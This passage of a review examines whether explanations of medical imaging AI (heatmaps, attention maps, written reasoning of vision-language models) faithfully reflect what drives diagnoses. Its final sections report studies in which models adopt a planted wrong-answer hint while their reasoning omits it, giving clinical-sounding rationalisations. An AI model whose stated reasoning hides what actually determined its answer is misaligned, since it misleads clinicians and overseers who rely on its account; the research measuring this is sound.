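Rudin proposes that people stop using opaque models for important decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, and perhaps that the law require this. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task, so that buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. However, the evidence Rudin cites for equal accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of arrests, and the individual pixels of a mammogram have no such meaning. The comparisons on thyroid, lung and tissue images showed that interpretable models lose anywhere from almost nothing to several points of accuracy on medical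 images.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that post-hoc explanations are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding", in which the user feels better informed about the model but isn't. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. Such explanations may mislead investigators who rely on them to find the cause of a mistake.

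Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, groups Babic and colleagues with Rudin as supporters of interpretable models, but in their own article they call for such models mainly in decisions about fairness, such as which patients should get a limited number of dialysis machines. For diagnosis, they think accuracy matters more than understanding if the opaque model is more accurate, and they want regulators to rely on well-designed clinical trials. They also accept post-hoc methods as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test.

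Ghassemi and co-authors likewise object mainly to using explanations for individual patients. According to Holm, they want developers to validate systems in many populations and to show that patients' outcomes improve. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing systems and catching their flaws and biases. An engineer with a thousand heatmaps can notice that many of them highlight the same scanner mark and then run a removal test. A radiologist looking at a single patient's heatmap has no others to compare it with and usually lacks the tools to run the test.

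Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation and explanation are compatible. Explanations could even spare researchers some trials by exposing clinically implausible models early. But their defence of explanations for individual patients applies mainly to records in which each entry, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. They concede that when an explanation highlights part of an image, the user can't know whether the AI recognised the same thing there as a human would.

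Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations more broadly. They argue that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a model's reasoning if it helps users predict how the output will respond to a change in the input. But an explanation has this benefit only if it passes the removal test. A radiologist who wrongly believes that the model relied on the margin will also wrongly predict its response to a smoother one. Their argument therefore supports honest summaries much better than it supports rationalisations. They also report gains in accuracy from heatmaps, but this is a separate matter, because a heatmap could direct a reader's attention to the right area whether or not the model used that area.

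### Trust based on testing

Grote credits the philosopher Alex John London with first arguing, in 2019, that doctors may not need to know how a medical AI reaches its conclusions if rigorous trials have shown it to be accurate. Medicine often produces treatments that work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing theories have also led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted it. London therefore wants medical AI to be tested like other interventions, preferably in randomised trials.

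Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base trust on the process that produces the result, an approach they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a model's output if the model is reliable, and they give four indicators of reliability:

- comparison of its results with known solutions and experimental data
- analysis of whether the results hold up or are artefacts of the model
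- a record of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

They doubt that explanations can replace these indicators, because the program that produces the explanation may be as opaque as the model. A user who accepts a heatmap has to trust the heatmap program, and would need a further explanation to justify that trust. This problem is serious when a language model writes the explanation. It is much less serious for occlusion, where the user only has to understand that covering part of an image lowered a score, and it hardly arises when the explanation is a sum of TI-RADS points.

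Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

Grote's main objection to London is that the results of a trial transfer less well to new settings for a diagnostic model than for a drug. One model for diabetic retinopathy had outperformed eye specialists during its development, but in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. A mammography model that relies on traits of one manufacturer's scanner could have an excellent record at one hospital and fail at another. Clinicians could not foresee that failure from the record alone, but they could if they knew what the diagnosis depended on. Grote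 also finds Durán and Jongsma's definition of reliability too weak, because a model that is only slightly better than a very poor one could meet it.

Holm also objects that doctors have to discuss decisions with patients. In Holm's example, an AI recommends removing both breasts, and telling the patient that the system has a good record hardly seems enough. That is surely right, but the patient most needs a justification of the operation, including its benefits and the alternatives, and a doctor may be able to give this without knowing how the AI ranked the treatments. If the doctor can't find grounds for the operation, a fluent justification from a language model would be no substitute.

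A 2025 review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against unexplained AI compelling for autonomous systems but not for medical AI in general. This fits the distinction between explaining and justifying. A radiologist who reads the same image as the AI can supply and check the justification for a diagnosis. Without a radiologist, the diagnosis can be justified only by the system's tested record and whatever its explanation correctly reveals about the computation.

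### Do doctors rationalise too?

Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, and that other people rely on them anyway. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point, citing work that criticises a double standard for humans and machines.

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of their own behaviour often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that both groups were drawing on common beliefs about what usually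 causes such behaviour. Such accounts would fail the swap test, much as GPT-4V's did.

Critics have replied that the shoppers probably compared the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse. Position would then have influenced their choice through a comparison they might have been able to report. Identical stockings also give no good reason to choose one pair over another, whereas a mammogram may contain a visible mass with a describable edge.

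Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists could tell abnormal from normal well above chance (equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.76), but they couldn't locate the abnormality better than chance. They could even identify abnormal cases above chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. If a radiologist had cited a spiculated mass as the reason for judging the healthy breast abnormal, that explanation would have been a rationalisation, because the image contained no mass.

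Radiologists normally look at an image for longer than a glimpse. Kundel and Nodine (1975) found that radiologists detected 70% of abnormal chest X-rays after a flash of a fifth of a second, and 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. They proposed that a quick overall impression guides a detailed search. If a radiologist starts with a suspicion and then finds spicules, that finding may well still affect the final report, since a smooth margin could have dispelled the suspicion.

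Radiologists and pathologists might also choose a category first and then pick descriptors to fit. BI-RADS leaves room for this because no formula links the descriptors to the category. TI-RADS leaves less room, although a reader who already wants a biopsy could record a doubtful shape as "taller than wide". Direct evidence about routine practice is scarce. The labels for GleasonXAI can't show which came first, because the pathologists had already seen a grade when they chose the findings. A better experiment would have some readers record the descriptors before the category and others record the category first, then compare the results.

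If doctors accept reasons that a radiologist puts into words after a fast judgement, they can't reject a model's reasons just because they were produced after its diagnosis. When used as justifications, both should be checked against the image in the same way.

A post-hoc rationalisation is much harder to excuse when someone presents its reasons as an account of how the model works. A radiologist who writes "spiculated" has normally looked at the margin, while a post-hoc text may be written without access to the process it describes. Radiologists are also unlikely to diagnose cancer from a scanner's characteristics, and colleagues can question them about a doubtful case. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Grote also cites the objection that a machine's malfunctions result from human design choices, which people need to be able to examine.

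Models are also far easier to test than radiologists. A radiologist who is shown the same mammogram twice, with one feature edited, may remember the first version. A developer can run a model on thousands of edited pairs without that problem, and so has little excuse for offering clinicians an explanation that nobody has put through the removal test.

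## Do heatmaps show what drove the diagnosis?

Researchers test heatmaps in three ways. They compare the coloured area with the area a radiologist marked, scramble the model to see whether the heatmap changes, and hide parts of the image to see whether the areas brightest on the heatmap affect the diagnosis most. Hiding parts of the image is a form of the removal test, and scrambling the model is a crude form of the swap test. Comparing the heatmap with a radiologist's marks is neither, because it changes nothing in the model or the image.

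### Overlap with a radiologist's marks

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the marked area. Intersection over union (IoU), a stricter score, divides the area that the map and the marks share by the total area they cover together. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two can disagree, with a map of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that counts as a hit although its IoU is only 0.078. A third score is the share of the map's total intensity, or mass, that falls inside the marks.

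These scores mean little without a control. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used two sets of chest X-rays. The marked areas covered an average of 18.1% of the image for COVID-19 infection and 1.4% for pneumothorax, so a map that coloured everything evenly would score about 18% on one set and 1% on the other. The position of the marked area also affects the score. An enlarged heart fills the middle of the chest, so a map that is always brightest in the middle will hit it every time. Careful researchers therefore check whether the map scores better against the real marked area than against a box shifted elsewhere on the X-ray or a box of random size, or whether it scores better than a shuffled version of the map.

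Saporta and colleagues provided the best-known benchmark, CheXlocalize. Radiologists outlined ten findings on chest X-rays, and a second group did the same for comparison. Of seven heatmap methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the second group's on average, and 66% lower for lung lesions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap with newly trained models. On 520 findings from that benchmark, Grad-CAM hit the outlined area 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as patches. The radiologists hit it 88.8% of the time. Bigger models don't seem to produce more accurate heatmaps. Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 networks with 7 to 303 million weights, and in most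 comparisons the deeper ones had no better-placed maps.

A low score is hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues' model was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (AUROC 0.969), but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time. The model may have relied on something other than the device, in which case the heatmap correctly exposed a fault in the model. Or the model may have used the device, and the heatmap was wrong. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

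A high overlap score is also hard to interpret. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a heatmap may cover a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, even if the model didn't use the lesion. Overlap therefore measures how plausible the heatmap looks, not whether the model used the lesion.

How plausible a heatmap looks isn't a good guide to whether the model is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest rather than the background, and tested whether this measure separated the model's correct positive findings from its wrong ones. For the convolutional network, the AUROC was 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training data, about the same as guessing, and 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The model's confidence was a better guide, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.685 respectively,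 and adding the map measure didn't meaningfully improve on it. Concentration on the chest is a loose measure of plausibility, since a map can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the lesion.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that don't need a radiologist. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised them. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses gave the same maps as one trained on the doctors' original diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

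Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in any picture without using a model. Such outlines look convincing because the objects people care about have edges.

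Scrambling the network quickly destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values in the integrated gradients map, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's change in brightness, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise. A radiologist might recognise the mass in such a map of a mammogram and take this as a sign that the model had used it.

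*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case for the test by showing that its outcome depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

Passing can also be close to automatic. Many convolutional networks, including the one Chapagai and colleagues used, compute the score by averaging each channel of the last layer over the whole image and adding up the averages with fixed weights $v_k$:

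$$y=b+\sum_k v_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=b+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here *b* is a constant and the other symbols are the same as in the Grad-CAM formula. Apart from a constant factor, the bracket on the right is the Grad-CAM value of one square before the method drops negative values. The map is therefore an exact rearrangement of the score, as Chapagai and colleagues put it, and not independent evidence about it. Replacing the weights $v_k$ with random numbers is almost certain to change the map, and when this was tried, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03. Grad-CAM is thus faithful to the last step of such a network. But each square in the last layer depends on a wide area of the X-ray, so the colour may not lie over the pixels that mattered.

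### Hiding parts of the image

The third kind of test directly measures how the highlighted areas affect the model's output. In a deletion test, software hides patches of the image in the order the map ranks them, starting with the highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. Suppose confidence in "malignant" is 90%. If hiding the top tenth of the patches lowers it to 30%, but hiding a random tenth lowers it only to 85%, the top-ranked patches mattered to the prediction. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order.

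As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the hidden patches. To measure how much, Poolpol and colleagues trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", then hid patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the transformer's computation. The table shows the average confidence over the whole deletion, so lower is better.

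| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM beat a random order by 0.176 with attention masking, but by only 0.008 with black patches. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patch was covered first. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that Grad-CAM was worthless for this model.

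HiResCAM, proposed as a more faithful version of Grad-CAM, did worse than Grad-CAM under all four conditions. Most methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed widely, which is further evidence that overlap with the lesion and faithfulness are separate. The study covers only one model, which was right only 57% of the time, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere. The effect of the fill is probably more general.

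### Vision-language models on chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied overlap and hiding tests to models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently. One fine-tuning adjusted five of the model's layers and the other adjusted all 34. The paper also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model. The main heatmap showed how much attention the model gave each part of the image as it prepared its answer.

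For the occlusion test, they divided each X-ray into 256 patches (64 for Qwen3-VL, to save memory), covered one patch at a time with grey, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then calculated the rank correlation between this occlusion map and the attention map. The correlation is 1 if the two maps rank the patches identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes for 637 of the cases.

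| Model | Cases | Correlation of attention with occlusion | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 474 | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | 474 | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 474 | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 637 | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 637 | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

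For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the patches that received more attention tended to matter slightly less. But the correlations were weak, and on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The attention maps are better described as nearly useless for finding the important patches than as systematically reversed. Other kinds of heatmap did no better for MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted any change in the model's preference, in either direction, as importance, integrated gradients had correlations with importance between −0.21 and −0.28.

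LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation should not count as a success, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding patches could therefore hardly change its output, so the correlation compares the attention map with a very faint signal.

A model's attention can overlap with the radiologists' boxes even when its answers depend little on the boxed area. Qwen3-VL had the largest share of attention inside the boxes, nearly 20%, but only 3% of the occlusion effect was there. Its attention map would have given a radiologist more reason to be reassured than any other model's, but that reassurance would have been less justified. MedGemma's answers, by contrast, depended on the boxed area more than its attention suggested.

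In the overlap test with controls, MedGemma's strongest attention overlapped the true box slightly less (0.037) than a shifted box (0.042), a distant random box (0.052) or a box of random size (0.048). Sadanandan and Behzadan then used 643 outlined findings from CheXlocalize. No heatmap for a vision-language model had more than 22% of its mass inside the outline.

Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as a check that the tests could detect a good map. On CheXlocalize, the Grad-CAM maps of both classifiers beat shuffled maps on every measure (p < 0.0001). This rules out the explanation that chest X-rays are too blurry, or the outlines too poor, for any map to succeed.

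However, the contrast is less sharp than the abstract suggests. One of the classifiers also placed only 20.9% of its heatmap mass inside the outlines, so the 22% ceiling doesn't separate the two kinds of model. That classifier's hit rate was 37.5%, while one method that multiplies attention by gradients reached up to 51% for MedGemma. Several of MedGemma's maps also did better than their shuffled controls.

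Sadanandan and Behzadan report only part of the protocol for the classifiers, although they write in the abstract that the classifiers passed "the same protocol". They give no PadChest box scores for them and no correlation with the occlusion of single patches, the test that produced the strongest evidence against the vision-language models. DenseNet121 is the only classifier with a result from a hiding test, an insertion score of 0.690 compared with 0.666 for a random order. That difference of 0.024 is statistically reliable but small, and the differences for the vision-language models were no larger in either direction. The classifiers' maps are therefore better placed than chance, and there is slight evidence that DenseNet121's maps are faithful.

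A third specialist, CheXagent, provides no attention map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random area of the same size. Hiding the box had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR, but on PadChest the difference could have been due to chance. A vision-language model can evidently base its answer on the right region in one collection of X-rays and not in another.

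The study tested only small, open models, with no more than 8 billion weights, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently. Outsiders can't inspect those systems' attention, although anyone who can submit an edited X-ray can run an occlusion test. Some findings are smaller than a patch, and others are much larger. An enlarged heart is still visible when one of its many patches is grey, so the occlusion map may underrate the right area. Sadanandan and Behzadan used grey for the main results and found no positive correlation with other fills, but they did not report removing patches from the computation, as Poolpol and colleagues did. The weak correlations could therefore reflect faults in the occlusion map as well as in the attention map. Even so, they don't justify showing a radiologist the attention map as the reason for the answer.

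### Attention maps on tissue slides

Hiding evidence is easier on tissue slides. A slide-level model accepts any number of tiles, so researchers can simply leave some out, with nothing to paint over. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, made this the basis of the largest comparison so far, with six methods, ten datasets and 60 combinations of data and model. They removed the tiles in steps of 1%, once starting with those the map ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. With a faithful map, the output changes quickly the first way and slowly the second. The score is the area between the two curves:

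$$\text{SRG}=\text{AUPC}_{\text{lowest first}}-\text{AUPC}_{\text{highest first}}$$

AUPC is the model's average output over the full sequence of tile removals. If the output averages 0.8 when the lowest-ranked tiles are removed first and 0.3 when the highest-ranked are removed first, the score is the difference, 0.5. A random heatmap scores about 0.

Single, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients did consistently well. Single, the simplest of the three, gives the model one tile at a time and uses the output as that tile's value. LRP passes the final score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. On each slide, the researchers ranked the six methods and a random map from 1 (best) to 7. Single averaged 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention maps and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in many settings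 they were hardly better than random.

This result matters because attention maps are the usual explanation for slide-level models. According to Li and Su, the tiles that existing attention-based methods pick out are neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. But Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that attention was more competitive in classification, which was the task for only four of their ten datasets. The other six were used to predict survival or a molecular measurement. For everyday diagnostic questions, such as whether a lymph node contains tumour, attention maps may be less misleading than the overall ranking implies.

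A method that scores well on average can still produce a poor map of a particular slide. *xMIL* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a head-and-neck tumour that the model wrongly classed as HPV-negative. The LRP map showed which tissue had counted against HPV, but neither the attention map nor the Single map explained the error.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps highlight the right places without relying on a pathologist's expectations. They trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast cancer tissue, then compared its heatmaps with laboratory measurements of where in the tissue the gene was active. The model had never received those local measurements. For the gene FASN, heatmaps from the three best methods had correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides, and attention did worse.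 The results show that this kind of test can be done, but four slides are too few to benchmark the methods.

### Do the methods disagree?

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) applied five variants of four explanation methods to three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. Its findings are milder than Yesil Science's account of them in *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026), which reported that the tools that explain cancer diagnoses to pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most" and that developers have to choose between maps that look right and maps that accurately reflect the model. The overlap figures below are for the most accurate network. The faithfulness figures measure the average drop in confidence as the top-ranked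 pixels were removed, and are averaged over all three networks.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU) | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The two columns rank the methods in the same order, except that SHAP moves from third place to first. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, is first in one column and a close second in the other, so using it sacrifices little of either quality. The maps also resembled each other, with Dice scores between pairs of methods ranging from 0.52 to 0.71. Costa da Silva describes the three most similar methods as converging on the same regions.

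The ranking is less certain than it looks. Costa da Silva reports that the difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP was not statistically significant, yet gives confidence intervals that are far apart. It is hard to see how both can be right. SHAP's lead in faithfulness may come partly from the test, which replaced pixels with the image's average value. Because SHAP ranks pixels individually, the test would have scattered small dots across the tissue, and these could have lowered the model's confidence by themselves.

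The overlap scores include only patches that the network correctly classified as cancer. They also lack a shifted or random control, even though any map would overlap with tumour in the patches that tumour fills completely. Agreement between methods is only partly reassuring, since all of them may highlight the same nuclei simply because they stand out.

Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks had better-placed heatmaps (rank correlation 0.81) and suggests this is indirect evidence that the networks did not rely on shortcuts. But the correlation is based on only three networks. Some of the 11 networks that Cedro and Chlebus tested predicted well even though almost none of the heatmap lay inside the marked area.

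## Does the reasoning a language model writes determine its answer?

Attention maps are a poor guide to what a vision-language model relied on, but many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text looks more promising because it becomes part of the model's input. If *x* is the image and *r* is the reasoning, the answer *y* comes from both:

$$r=g(x),\qquad y=h(x,r)$$

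Unlike the last step of a concept bottleneck, *h* also receives the image *x*, so the answer may depend on the reasoning or come directly from the image. If it comes directly from the image, reasoning that cites a spiculated margin could still explain the answer correctly if the spicules in the image led to it, but is a rationalisation if they did not.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer in two main ways. One is to add a misleading cue to the input, such as a note that a senior radiologist considers the mass benign. If the answer switches to "benign" and the reasoning cites a smooth margin without mentioning the note, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. The other is to leave the input alone and edit the reasoning, for example by changing "spiculated" to "circumscribed", and see whether the answer changes to match. In *Beyond What They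 Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) trace both designs to 2023 work on text-only language models by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues.

A model can fail the test of whether its reasoning mentions a cue but pass the test of whether editing the reasoning changes the answer. Suppose the radiologist's note leads the model to write "circumscribed", and that word leads it to answer "benign". Editing the word would have changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentions the note. Omitting a cue therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, though a reader can't learn from the reasoning why the model called the margin circumscribed.

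### Adding a misleading cue

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Moll and colleagues ran the cue test on chest X-ray questions. They added a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and a model's accuracy did not predict the quality of its explanations.

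In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 text-only medical exam questions. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without the hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Gave the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
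| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The figures in the last column may be slightly too low, because software searched the reasoning for set phrases and could have missed a subtle mention. Following the hint can make sense, since these models are trained to treat what a user tells them as information. But a doctor who read ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasoning would have found only clinical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

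Claude gave the hinted answer about 80% of the time, whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every worked example was option B. This cue had almost no effect on the answers, so there was nothing to disclose in the reasoning.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues used non-medical images to look more closely at whether disclosing a misleading cue is associated with resisting it. In one task, the model had to name the colour of a polygon, and marks on the image indicated a wrong option. The open model Qwen2.5-VL had answered all 50 of these questions correctly without cues.

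| Cue | Gave the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks on the image and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model was wrong more often with the written hint, but someone who counted only the silent errors would conclude that the hint had made it much more trustworthy. The disclosure was also partial, because in 35 of the 49 wrong answers in the second row, the reasoning mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

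Asking the model to disclose cues did not reliably help either. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-VL to describe its evidence and mention any cues, its silent errors on 40 polygon questions fell from 6 to 0, but it still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83% to 95%.

Newer commercial models gave mixed results. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 gave the wrong answer that the cue favoured on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned a cue. On recoloured photographs, it did not follow the cue in any of 48 cases. Results on one task evidently don't carry over to another, so none of these percentages should be applied to mammograms or tissue slides. Hospitals have similar cues, though. A referral letter that names a suspected disease is a written hint, and an arrow left on a scan by an earlier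 reader is a mark on the image.

### Editing the reasoning

Bhowal and Mahanta ran the second test on images from VQA-RAD, a public set of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans with questions that clinicians wrote about them. They tested two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each.

Each model first wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side of the body, the size of a lesion or whether a finding was present, and recorded the answer that the edited reasoning implied. For example, LLaVA-Med wrote in one explanation that the outline of the heart appeared enlarged. An edit might change "enlarged" to "normal in size", which would imply "no" to a question about whether the heart was enlarged. The model that wrote the original reasoning then answered again with the edited version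 in its place.

The results cover only closed questions, mostly yes-or-no, for which the edit implied a different answer from the model's answer with its original reasoning. That left 388 to 479 questions per model and condition. The test counts an answer as following the edit only if it changes to the implied answer, which is stricter than counting any change.

Bhowal and Mahanta gave the model each edited text in two ways. In one, they put the text in place of the model's own reasoning, followed by the marker that opens the answer, so the model only had to continue. In the other, they put the same text in a new prompt under the label "Evidence", with an instruction to rely on nothing else. As a control, they reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical detail.

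| Change to the reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Detail edited, placed as the model's own words: answer followed | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Detail edited, presented as outside evidence: answer followed | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Reworded only, placed as the model's own words: answer changed | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Reworded only, presented as outside evidence: answer changed | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last two rows show that the models were responding to the clinical content and not merely to new wording.

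### Why the placement changes the verdict

LLaVA-Med appears to mostly follow an edited version of its reasoning when the edit is placed in its own text, but to mostly ignore it when the edit is presented as evidence. Bhowal and Mahanta tested the same questions both ways. On 190 questions, the model followed the edit only when it was in the model's own text, and on 7 it did so only when the edit was presented as evidence.

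The likely reason is that the model can weigh outside evidence against the image, whereas it has to continue text placed in its own response, and its training rewards continuations that fit what came before. Telling the model that it wrote the text does not have the same effect as placing the text there. When the prompt labelled the edited text "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% under the neutral label "Evidence".

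MedGemma was affected less by placement and more by instructions. It changed its answer 55.9% of the time when told to rely only on the evidence and 46.9% of the time without that instruction, so part of its apparent use of the text came from following the instruction. It also followed the text slightly less often when the text was labeled as coming from a medical student (42.5%) rather than a senior radiologist (46.1%).

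Bhowal and Mahanta regard the first placement as the stronger test, and they are probably right, because models put their reasoning there in ordinary use. On that test, neither model's written reasoning is always a rationalisation. But the answer stayed the same in 23.8% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 38.4% for MedGemma, even though the text now supported the opposite answer. A radiologist reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of these cases.

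How often the answer followed an edit depended heavily on the kind of detail changed. When the edit was in the model's own words, the answer followed a change from present to absent, or the reverse, in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. A mistake about the side can lead to an operation on the wrong part of the body, but the answer followed a change of side in only 17.2% and 47.4% of cases. These figures are rough because only 29 and 38 questions involved the side. LLaVA-Med followed changes of side less than changes to any other clinical detail, whether the edit was in its own words or came as outside evidence. MedGemma followed them least only when the edit came as outside evidence (26.3%). When the edit was in its own words, it followed changes of location (42.1%) and density (38.5%) even less.

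### Following the reasoning or following the answer inside it

LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and MedGemma's 29.5. Reasoning that short often just states the answer. Changing "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal" before asking whether the heart is enlarged is nearly the same as writing "no" in the model's text. The answer then depends on the text, but hardly on a chain of reasoning.

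Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL and varied the text before its answer. Their results suggest that this text can affect the answer.

| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 |
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 of 50 |
| The model's reasoning from the photograph without cues | 30 of 50 |
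| Only the answer from the photograph without cues | 38 of 50 |
| The reasoning without cues, with anything identifying the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone worked better than the full reasoning, and the reasoning was nearly useless once the answer was removed. The edited versions were mostly generic remarks about strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning would also be useless. Still, showing that a model follows its reasoning requires a control of this kind, which Bhowal and Mahanta's study lacks.

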